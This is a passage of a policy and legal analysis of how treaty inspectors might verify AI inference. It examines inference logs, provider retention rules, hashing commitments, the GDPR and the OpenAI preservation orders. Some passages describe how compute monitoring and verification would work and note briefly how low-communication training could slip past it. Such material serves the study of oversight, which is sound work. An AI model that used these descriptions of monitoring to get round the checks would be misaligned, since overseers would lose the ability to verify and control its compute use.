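# User Privacy, Data Protection Law and State Secrecy in the Treaty Monitoring of AI Inference

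## What would a treaty need to learn about AI inference, and what do the logs contain?

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce outputs, such as a chat answer or computer code. During training, thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The weights normally stay fixed after that, and each user request starts a new round of inference. The provider's computers split the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), pass them through the model and compute the reply one token at a time.

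AI laws have based their thresholds on the computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps that chips perform). A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither threshold attaches any duty to inference.

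Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements under which foreign inspectors would check how data centres use their chips, including those that serve users. No such agreement is in force. The inspectors would need evidence about inference, and the records containing it also contain people's letters, companies' plans and officials' drafts. The rule that inspectors are checking determines how much of this material anyone would have to look at.

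### One request and its log

A patient who cannot understand a letter from a cardiologist might paste it into a chatbot, attach a photograph of a packet of tablets, and ask whether the new medicine is safe to take with the old one. The letter gives the patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis, and the doctor's name. The model generates some intermediate reasoning and a reply, and the provider's servers record the request in an inference log.

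Such a log contains content, which is what the user and the model wrote, and metadata, which is everything else. The table shows an example entry for this request, with invented values in the kinds of field that providers document.

| Field | In the patient's case | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The letter and the question | Content |
| Attached file | Photograph of the packet | Content |
| Reasoning | The model's intermediate working | Content |
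| Output | The reply | Content |
| Account | Account number, with the name and payment details behind it | Metadata |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 21:14 | Metadata |
| Region | Europe | Metadata |
| Model version | Name and release of the model | Metadata |
| Token counts | 1,500 in; 1,000 out, of which 600 for reasoning | Metadata |
| Safety result | "No violation", from an automatic classifier | Metadata derived from content |

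If the patient asks a follow-up question, the earlier exchange normally goes through the model again, so the letter also appears in the next log entry.

The token counts matter most for measuring computation. Ansari found that all four large providers studied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI) report them for each request. Anthropic's usage record also separates newly computed tokens from those read from a cache. But a token count is not a count of operations, because a large model does far more arithmetic per token than a small one. Ansari also notes that the region field records where a request entered the system and where the provider routed it, but not which machine processed it.

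Metadata can reveal a lot. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, and if it labels an account "self-harm", the label reveals the subject of a conversation that may no longer exist. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lets business customers choose the region where it stores their content, but this choice does not cover what it calls system data, which includes account details, usage statistics, billing records and the templates that customers write to fix the form of the model's replies. An outsider could learn something from a clinic's template with a field for HIV status, even without any patient records.

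Providers built these logs to bill customers and catch abusers. Under a treaty, the party under suspicion would instead be the provider or the state behind it, and everything in the log, including the model's name, would be that party's own claim. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use, but rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself.

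### How long providers keep the records

According to its documentation as of November 2026, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. These logs may contain prompts and responses. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. What it keeps, and for how long, also depends on the features a customer uses. OpenAI keeps stored conversations until the customer deletes them, and it creates no abuse-monitoring log for audio transcription requests.

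Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days as a rule. But according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it keeps text that its classifiers have flagged as a violation for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven, so this metadata can remain for five years after the content is deleted. Our patient would more likely use a consumer app. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises to remove chats that users delete from its back-end systems within 30 days, with a separate rule for users who let it train on their chats. Google's Vertex AI keeps abuse-monitoring data for longer, 90 days in its standard tier and 60 days for certain advanced models, according to the documentation that Ansari saved in May 2026.

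Some business customers get a stricter promise, which the industry calls zero data retention. OpenAI grants it on application and then leaves customer content out of its abuse logs. Encrypted intermediate results may still stay on the chip's local machine for up to 24 hours, so that a repeated prompt takes less computation to process. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Account and usage data remain too, because the promise covers only content.

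The newest models have made this promise harder to keep. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, because, according to its *Covered Models*, some forms of misuse show up only across many requests. Customers with zero retention who wanted these models had to turn retention on for the workspaces concerned. On 19 August 2026 OpenAI previewed a way to offer zero retention for frontier models, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that under the new system, Private Safety Processing, the customer holds either the stored content or the keys to it. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff receive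 only the category and severity of an alert.

The contrast has since narrowed. Anthropic is phasing in a similar arrangement from autumn 2026, with monitoring data kept in cloud storage that the customer controls. In the meantime, it offers eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models for internal use. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs that human reviewers cannot access or, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, let staff review what its classifiers flag.

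If inspectors came every 90 days, the interval at which one draft agreement would have states update their chip registers, a provider that deletes content after 30 days would have deleted the content from the first 60 days. For a hospital with zero retention, the provider would have metadata but no content. Data protection law limits how far a treaty could extend these retention periods.

### Why inspectors would look at inference at all

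That draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, though they say the political will for it does not yet exist. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from inspectors. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

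Inspectors would have to look at inference because running existing models would stay legal and the same chips can also be used for training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. By the same arithmetic, a data centre with 10,000 such chips could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. If the operator served customers with nine-tenths of the chips and secretly trained on the rest, the run would take twelve days. To rule this out, inspectors would need a fairly exact account of what the other 9,000 chips were doing.

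A second worry is that an existing model could do forbidden work. The draft prohibits research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, and an AI system could carry out such research by inference alone. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an old one is not engaged in dangerous tasks. They were somewhat reassured that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much through inference. There is less reason for reassurance now, since Anthropic justifies its special rules for the 2026 models by citing a substantial step up in areas such as software engineering and scientific reasoning. The MIRI group had warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer capabilities grew before an agreement.

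Using more computation at inference also makes a given model more capable. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this "inference gain". They give the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on a series of benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ when it reasons at length or samples many answers. The MIRI ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, so if a treaty limited only training, a permitted model could have the abilities of a banned one.

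Finally, someone may serve a model that inspectors don't know about, or a stolen one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) regard monitoring all copies of a deployed model as critical to many policy goals, but difficult because monitors must first know of every copy. They suggest securing the weights so that they cannot leave a data centre, and then closely monitoring that data centre. Testing public chatbots from outside would not be enough, because it would miss private deployments that produce disinformation or cyber attacks.

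### Who declares what, and what a hash does

Most proposals for checking such things share a structure described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND. A prover, the state or company that runs the data centre, must show a verifier, a foreign state or international body, that it complies. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects as a third party, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other.

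The prover first declares which large clusters it has and what it uses them for. A workload declaration for inference would state which model ran, on which inputs, with which outputs and how much computation. If it included the inputs and outputs in full, it would give the cardiologist's letter to a foreign power. Baker and colleagues therefore assume that provers would make and check their declarations through technology that keeps the contents confidential. The simplest tool for this is the hash.

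A hash is a short fingerprint of data. A standard function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, commonly 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. If the provider hands over a request's hash on the day of the request, it must produce the original text if the verifier later picks out that request, because any altered text would give a different hash. Cryptographers call a hash handed over in this way a commitment.

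Hashing does not always hide a short prompt. Someone who suspects that the prompt read "yes, please" can hash those words and compare the results, so careful designs mix a secret random string into the text first. Hashing also does not make a record true. If a provider logs a false model name, the hash only commits the provider to that false record. The commitment is useful only while the data behind it still exist, so a provider that deletes prompts after 30 days cannot answer questions about them afterward.

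Baker and colleagues split the verifier's work into two halves, declared uses and undeclared ones, and each half into two tasks:

- **1A:** check that declared work happened as declared, for instance that the declared model did produce the declared output.
- **1B:** check that the work, once truthfully declared, obeys the rules. A prover might honestly declare something forbidden and hope that nobody notices.
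- **2A:** check that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work. This property is completeness.
- **2B:** check that there are no undeclared clusters.

Logs help with task 1A and, for some rules, with 1B. They need outside support for 2A, such as power meters or network equipment, because a log cannot show what its keeper left out. They are nearly useless for 2B, where a verifier would turn to chip registers, whistleblowers and intelligence services. Baker and colleagues judge a scheme by its weakest part, because a prover who wants to cheat will choose the task where cheating is least likely to be detected.

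Engineers have begun to work on some of the tasks separately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, addresses 1A and 2A, but not 1B or the question of which workloads a treaty should allow. This division matters for privacy because only 1B could raise questions about what people wrote, and only under certain rules.

### The least information that each rule needs

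The table below sorts possible rules by what a verifier would have to know. The rules from Baker and colleagues are hypothetical examples of what states might agree on. The MIRI rules come from the draft text and its commentary.

| Rule | Published version | Least information needed | Must the check examine content for its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computation | Scher and colleagues: a technical body may limit the number or rate of operations on monitored chips | Totals | No |
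| No hidden training | Scher and colleagues: no training above 10²⁴ FLOP, verified at the chips | Type of workload | No |
| Approved models only | Baker and colleagues: no large-scale deployment of a model while it poses unmanageable risks | Model identity | No |
| Safeguards switched on | Baker and colleagues: filters on inputs, checks on outputs | Identity of the safety software | No |
| No forbidden uses | Scher and colleagues: no prohibited research; Baker and colleagues: limits on military use | Content | Yes |

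Only the last kind of rule requires a person or machine to interpret what users wrote. The first four can still involve users' text, in ways that differ by row.

A cap on computation requires the least information to verify. A verifier who knows the number of chips, their speed and their power draw can estimate how much they computed without reading what users wrote. The verifier could also check this estimate against token totals if they knew the size of the model. The MIRI draft sets no numerical limit on inference, but it would let its technical body restrict how fast the chips run.

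To detect hidden training, a verifier has to distinguish training from inference. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging large updates, whereas a group of chips answering questions sends out little more than text. To exploit this difference, Scher and Thiergart propose connecting, say, 128 chips to each other at high speed and giving the group an outside connection that is fast enough for tokens but too slow for training updates. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not need to see code or prompts. However, training methods that communicate less could work over a slower connection. Scher and Thiergart count advances in such distributed training among the core difficulties of verification, and the MIRI draft restricts research into training methods designed to escape monitored facilities.

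Checking which model ran is the first task that involves users' text. The log names a model, but the provider wrote the log, so the verifier wants independent evidence that the output came from the declared weights. One way to get it is to run the recorded prompt through the declared model on separate machines and see whether it produces the recorded output. The patient's letter must then be stored somewhere and processed on a machine that the provider may not own, which is a real loss of privacy. But the check only compares two strings of tokens, so it works the same way whatever the prompt is about.

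A safeguard such as a filter that blocks requests for nerve agents does read the patient's letter, but it does so for the provider, who in many cases already runs such a filter. The verifier needs to know only whether the approved version of the filter was running and whether every request went through it. A hash of the program could help to settle the first question. Testers can judge how well the filter works by trying it on their own prompts. They can also check a rule that models must pass safety evaluations without seeing any user's text, provided they write the questions themselves. If they instead assess samples of real conversations, as Baker and colleagues allow when they speak of evaluating outputs in deployment, the rule belongs in the last row of the table.

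Forbidden uses are different because the violation lies in the content of the text. A hash doesn't reveal whether a request was for help with a banned chip design or a school essay, and both requests may run on the same approved model with the same filters and similar token counts. A person or a program has to read the text, including innocent text, because there is no other way to establish that the cardiologist's letter contains no prohibited research. Companies have software that does this for their own policies, particularly on biological weapons. Scher and colleagues doubt whether that monitoring is comprehensive, and they leave open how hard it would be to monitor inference for a treaty. In a footnote, they ask that the international body see only what it needs, without access to military secrets or sensitive user data on the chips, and they allow less intrusive methods at secret sites.

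Small offences are harder still to detect. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips working over several months, and many of these methods rely on sampling and approximation. A single dangerous conversation may occupy a few chips for a few minutes. Of their six approaches, they think only two might reach small deployments of a frontier model: security features inside the chips and devices that tap the connections between them. Both need substantial further research. Detection would also be harder if misuse emerges only across many requests, which is Anthropic's reason for its 30-day rule. A verifier would then have to look at many people's requests together, and somebody would have to store them in the meantime.

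## Does the GDPR allow providers to keep prompts for treaty inspection?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long a provider may hold the patient's cardiology letter. It has applied since May 2018 to companies established in the EU and to companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU, so an American company whose chatbot has European users must comply. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a consumer chatbot, the controller is the provider. If a hospital sends the letter through an API, the hospital is normally the controller and the provider is its processor, which handles the data on the hospital's instructions.

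Ansari observes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. No treaty is in force, so a lawyer would have to reason from the GDPR's text and from court judgments about telephone records, bank creditors and airline passengers. On that reasoning, a provider could not lawfully stockpile conversations for inspectors on its own initiative. EU or national law could require it to keep some data, but probably not everyone's full conversations for years.

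### Are prompts, outputs and hashes personal data?

Under Article 4, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The letter names the patient and the cardiologist, so it is personal data about both. A prompt without names usually counts too, because the log connects it to an account and the account to a payment card.

The EU Court of Justice took a similarly broad view of written opinions in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for EU bodies, that the SRB had not told them about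 Deloitte, and the EDPS agreed. The General Court annulled the EDPS's decision, but on 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back.

According to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to the people who hold them. The regulator therefore did not have to analyse the comments' content, purpose or effects to establish that they related to their authors. Many prompts also express a person's thinking. The Court also held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. The same comment could be personal data for the Single Resolution Board, which had the key to the codes, but not for a recipient with no realistic way of finding the author. However, the duty to inform people depends on the controller's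 position when it collects the data. A provider would therefore have to tell its users that a verifier will receive hashes of their prompts, even if the verifier could never link a hash to a person. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts points out in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that the GDPR has identical definitions.

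The legal status of a hash depends on who holds it and what other data still exists. For the provider, a hash filed beside an account number is personal data even after the provider has deleted the text, since the entry still shows that this customer made a request at 21:14. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), classed hashing as pseudonymisation rather than anonymisation, because outsiders can guess likely inputs and hash them to check for a match. A provider that had mixed a secret random string into each text before hashing it could later delete the text, the string, the account number and the exact time. Nobody could then connect the remaining 64-character hash to a person, and there is a good argument that it would no longer be personal data.

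The verifier has a weaker argument than Deloitte had that it holds no personal data. In *Breyer* (2016) the Court treated a visitor's dynamic IP address as personal data for a website operator, because the operator had legal means of getting the visitor's name from the internet provider. A treaty that entitled inspectors to demand the text corresponding to any hash would give them comparable means for as long as the text existed. Inspectors who could only have the text re-run inside a sealed facility, and who received only the verdict, could argue more convincingly that they held no personal data.

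The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else can. A verifier that held only hashes would benefit. The campaign network EDRi objects in *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) that two companies in one processing chain could then disagree about whether the same dataset is personal data. The EDPB and the EDPS also opposed the change.

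The member states have taken the regulators' side. The Council of the EU announced their position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it keeps the existing definition and adds wording on standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament has yet to settle its position, and Duball (2026) reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that the final negotiations between the institutions had not begun by 23 November. The responsible commissioner hoped that Parliament would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, but a parliamentary adviser expected it to take longer. For now, a treaty drafter has to work with the existing definition and the *SRB* judgment.

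### Which legal basis could support a treaty log?

Under Article 6, a controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. Consent is unsuitable for inspection because users can withdraw it at any time, and those with something to hide would withdraw it. The contract with the patient covers answering the question about the tablets, but not proving treaty compliance to a foreign state.

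Legitimate interest is more flexible. It allows a company to process data for its own purposes or someone else's, if the processing is necessary and the users' interests do not outweigh those purposes. A provider can argue that abuse monitoring meets this test. But in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the Court held that a private company cannot, in principle, rely on legitimate interest to gather data for law enforcement, because that aim is unrelated to its commercial activity. Meta could do it only where a legal obligation made it necessary. Collecting logs for treaty inspectors looks much the same. A provider might reply that it has a commercial interest in a clean compliance record because it needs one to stay in business, but it would still have to persuade a regulator that this interest outweighs the privacy of every user.

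That leaves legal obligation, which fits the provider, and public task, which fits a national inspectorate. Both must be based on EU law or the law of a member state to which the controller is subject, and that law must pursue a public interest and be proportionate to it. A treaty would not be enough until it became part of EU or national law in terms clear enough for companies and users to foresee its effects. Legislators would have to specify who keeps which records, for how long and for whom. Such a law matters even more for the hospital's letter, because Article 28 requires a processor to follow its customer's instructions, and to delete or return the data when the service ends, unless EU or national law requires otherwise.

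The rules for sensitive data are stricter. Article 9 bans the processing of data that reveal health, political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin, trade union membership or sexual orientation, among other things, unless a listed exception applies. Legitimate interest is not on the list. The Court reads these categories broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024) it treated customers' online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the medicines needed no prescription, which suggests that the patient's photograph of a tablet packet is health data too. In the Meta case it held that when a company collects sensitive and other data together without separating them, the ban covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. A day's chat logs are such a set, and separating them would require a program to read them all.

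Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but users cannot give it for other people they write about, such as a parent whose dementia they ask a chatbot about. A treaty would more plausibly rely on Article 9(2)(g), which covers processing for reasons of substantial public interest. This exception again requires an EU or national law, which must also respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain specific safeguards for the people concerned.

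### How long could the logs stay, and could users delete them?

Even with such a law, the principles in Article 5 would limit what providers could keep. A provider that collected the letter to answer a question may not use it for an unrelated purpose unless a necessary and proportionate law allows this, for example to protect national security or defence. The law would have to name treaty verification as the purpose and rule out others, because police forces, tax offices and litigants would otherwise soon ask for access to the archive.

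Article 5 also restricts personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, so whether an archive is lawful depends partly on what inspection technically requires. If inspectors can establish which model ran from hashes and a small sample of texts about as reliably as from a full archive, the full archive is unnecessary.

Providers must also delete or anonymise data once the purpose no longer requires them. The Hungarian telecoms company Digi copied customers' data into a test database to deal with a technical fault and left the copy there until an ethical hacker got into it. In *Digi* (2022), the Court held that a company may not keep such a copy for longer than it needs to run the tests and correct errors. Logs kept for a possible inspection have no natural end date, so the law would have to set one, such as the date on which inspectors finish checking a given week's logs.

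EU law already makes some companies keep the content of conversations for inspectors. Under the MiFID II directive, investment firms record telephone calls and electronic messages about client orders and store them for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. This is the best European precedent for a treaty log, but its scope is much narrower. The firms record conversations about transactions, after warning the clients, whereas a chatbot log would also contain what users say about their illnesses, marriages and employers.

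Users can ask a controller to erase their data, and the controller normally has one month to respond. Article 17 allows it to refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data. Legislators would probably have to use this exception and require providers to keep prompts for at least a short time. If deletion requests always took effect at once, a provider could hide forbidden work by running it under invented accounts and then sending itself deletion requests.

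### Does national security remove these limits?

The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A defence ministry that runs a model on its own computers for military purposes is therefore exempt. A government order to keep logs for security reasons does not extend that exemption to a chatbot company. In *Privacy International* (2020) and *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU law applies when a state imposes such duties on private communications companies. Only measures that the state carries out itself, without requiring the companies to process data, fall outside EU law.

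Article 23 provides a more limited exception, under which EU or national legislation may restrict users' rights, including erasure and access, to safeguard national security, defence or other important public interests. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate and respect the essence of fundamental rights. Where relevant, the legislation must also specify details such as the categories of data, the storage periods and the safeguards against abuse. A state cannot use Article 23 to waive the requirement for a legal basis or the rules for sensitive data.

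Governments have tested how far such powers reach by ordering telecoms companies to keep records of everybody's communications. These records were metadata, such as who called whom, when and from where. The main judgments are these:

| Judgment | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | EU directive: keep everyone's telephone and internet metadata for 6 to 24 months | Invalid |
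| *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) | Swedish and British laws with a similar duty | General retention unlawful for fighting crime; targeted retention possible |
| *Privacy International* (2020) | British companies to pass metadata in bulk to the intelligence agencies | Unlawful, even for national security |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | French and Belgian retention laws | General retention possible only against a serious and genuine threat to national security, present or foreseeable, for a limited time and under independent review |
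| *SpaceNet* (2022) | German law: ten weeks for traffic data, four for location data | Unlawful for fighting crime, despite the short periods |

A rule for AI conversations would probably face at least as much difficulty. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court found that the directive left the essence of privacy intact because it did not give access to the content of communications. A year later, in *Schrems*, it held that a law granting public authorities generalised access to content does violate that essence, which no public interest can justify. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court also ruled separately under the GDPR that France could not require internet access and hosting providers to retain personal data about their services generally and indiscriminately. Lawyers can dispute whether a chatbot that stores its users' past conversations is a hosting provider, but the rights to privacy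 and data protection in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights apply in either case.

The treaty's defenders could answer that the provider is a party to the chat, rather than a third party intercepting a confidential exchange between two people. It has to process the text to reply and often already keeps it for a month. The telecoms rulings also concerned records that the authorities could use to reconstruct individual lives, while a re-run only compares tokens and need not show an inspector anything. The full Court has given weight to safeguards of this sort. In a 2024 judgment on French anti-piracy rules, it accepted the general retention of internet addresses where a genuinely watertight separation from other data prevented anyone from drawing precise conclusions about private life. The treaty's objective of preventing a dangerous AI system is also closer to national security than to ordinary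 policing.

The argument about access is the better of these. *Schrems* concerned authorities who could read content, and it does not obviously cover a law under which the provider stores the text and the inspectors never see it. But the Court has also held repeatedly that retention itself interferes with privacy, whether or not anyone later uses the data. The national security argument can justify general retention only for a limited period. *La Quadrature du Net* allows a state to extend that period while the threat persists, but the Court has since insisted that the threat must be more specific than a general and permanent risk of tensions. An AI treaty would run for decades, so its supporters would have to show a specific threat each time the retention order was renewed. The Court's passenger data judgment, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), suggests what it might tolerate in a permanent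 scheme. It accepted that states could keep all the covered air passengers' booking records for an initial six months, but not for five years when nothing suggested that the passenger posed a risk.

### The OpenAI logs

A court in New York has made a provider keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles for training, and other news organisations joined the litigation. They wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, declined to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May the company had not said it would separate or anonymise them without an order. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed it to preserve all output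 logs that it would otherwise delete, even where "numerous privacy laws and regulations" might require deletion.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Customers with zero-retention agreements were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their text.

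OpenAI (2025) protested in a letter to the judge the next day that the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang refused to reconsider, but stressed at a hearing on 27 May that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that Stein thought it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. Treaty inspectors would likewise worry that some records had been deleted to hide violations.

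From 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to preserve new logs, under an agreement recorded in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). It still had to keep the logs already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The law firm Duane Morris, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, attributes the European exception to privacy compliance and adds that the parties agreed on continued preservation for selected accounts.

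An American order applied to Europeans' deleted chats for about four months. That order could not serve as a legal obligation under the GDPR, because it was not EU law or the law of a member state. OpenAI could have claimed a legitimate interest in defending itself in court, and Articles 9 and 17 both contain exceptions for legal claims. In its published answer to whether the order violated the GDPR, the company did not say yes or no, but said that it was complying because it had to follow the law and that it was challenging the order. A treaty inspection is not a legal claim, so providers could not use the same exceptions for it.

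The plaintiffs also wanted to see some of the logs. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of them, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), and the two sides argued over a sample of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) explains that OpenAI had drawn the sample at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, leaving out business and API customers. The company offered to search it for conversations involving the plaintiffs' work and to produce only those. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million logs in de-identified form. Wang refused to reconsider in December because, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk when the logs were de-identified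 and a protective order limited their use. Stein agreed on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

A European court would instead have asked whether the recipients could reasonably identify the people who wrote the conversations. Removing names often does not prevent this, because a conversation that mentions a rare illness, a small town and a particular job may still identify its author. The court would also have asked whether OpenAI's proposed search was a less intrusive way to obtain the same evidence.

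De-identification caused trouble for the plaintiffs too. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and concealing its search tools for two years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A Ukrainian report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), says the plaintiffs also allege that the sample was so heavily redacted that the court called it unusable, and that OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million de-identified chats before the lawsuit began. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

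Redacted text would be even less useful for treaty inspection. A lawyer looking for copied newspaper articles can work around a missing name, but a re-run needs the exact prompt, because replacing "Mrs Novak" with "[NAME]" changes the input and possibly every token of the answer.

### Two schemes compared

Suppose legislators are choosing between two rules for providers under a treaty. The first requires providers to keep all plaintext for three years. The second requires them to keep hashes for three years and delete the plaintext after 30 days. A lawyer would ask the same four questions about both.

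| Question | Keep all plaintext for three years | Keep hashes, delete plaintext after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Is it personal data? | Yes, throughout | The text, yes. The hashes, yes while the provider can link them to a user; later perhaps not |
| What is the legal basis? | A new EU or national law with strong safeguards for sensitive data | A new law for the hashes and inspections; the provider's existing basis for any text it already keeps |
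| Does it respect purpose, minimisation, storage and erasure? | Probably not, if a sample would do; the law must suspend erasure for three years | Largely; the law must suspend erasure briefly, and for longer only for selected texts |
| Could national security justify it? | Perhaps in an emergency, for a limited time | The hashes may not need it; compulsory storage of text might |

The plaintext rule fails mainly on the third and fourth questions. A provider that handled a billion requests a day (a hypothetical figure) would hold about 1.1 trillion exchanges after three years, and inspectors would check almost none of them. Encryption and sealed facilities would reduce the risk of misuse, but they would not make it necessary to keep the unchecked texts. Even a court that accepted the treaty as a matter of national security would probably ask why the state needed a permanent archive of content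 when *La Quadrature du Net* allowed only temporary orders for metadata.

The 30-day limit does not make the hash rule safe by itself. The German law in *SpaceNet* limited retention to four and ten weeks and still failed, so a law that forced every provider to keep every text for 30 days could fail too. It would be safer to leave the existing deletion periods alone and add duties only for the hashes and a sample of the texts. The verifier would receive each day's hashes and pick some at random within a few days, and the provider would freeze only the texts behind those hashes until the re-run was over. If the verifier picked 10,000 a day and finished each check within 30 days, the provider would have at most 300,000 frozen texts at any time. The provider would also have to keep the random strings for those texts, and would delete both once the check was complete.

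Hospitals with zero retention would still need a separate rule. Their provider has no 30-day store to sample from, and a law that created one would remove the protection the hospitals applied for. Legislators could instead require the provider to select requests as they arrive, using a random procedure that the verifier controls, and keep only those. The provider would then store a few patients' letters for some weeks against the hospitals' instructions, and legislators would have to justify that under Article 9(2)(g).

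## Can user data be passed to foreign or international inspectors?

Even if EU law required a provider to keep the cardiologist's letter for a treaty check, the provider would need a separate legal basis for showing it to an inspector from outside the EU. Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU so that nobody can escape the regulation by sending data abroad. American rules limit what data may reach China, and Chinese rules limit what may reach foreign authorities. Both sets of rules allow for international agreements, so the two governments could remove most of the obstacles with a treaty. The EU has less freedom, because its Court of Justice can block a treaty that breaches fundamental rights, as it did in 2017 with an agreement on air passengers' data.

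### What counts as a transfer

The export rules apply when three conditions hold, according to an EDPB test that Mondaq summarises. The exporter must be subject to the GDPR for the processing in question. It must send the data, or otherwise make them available, to another organisation. The recipient must be in a country outside the EU or be an international organisation.

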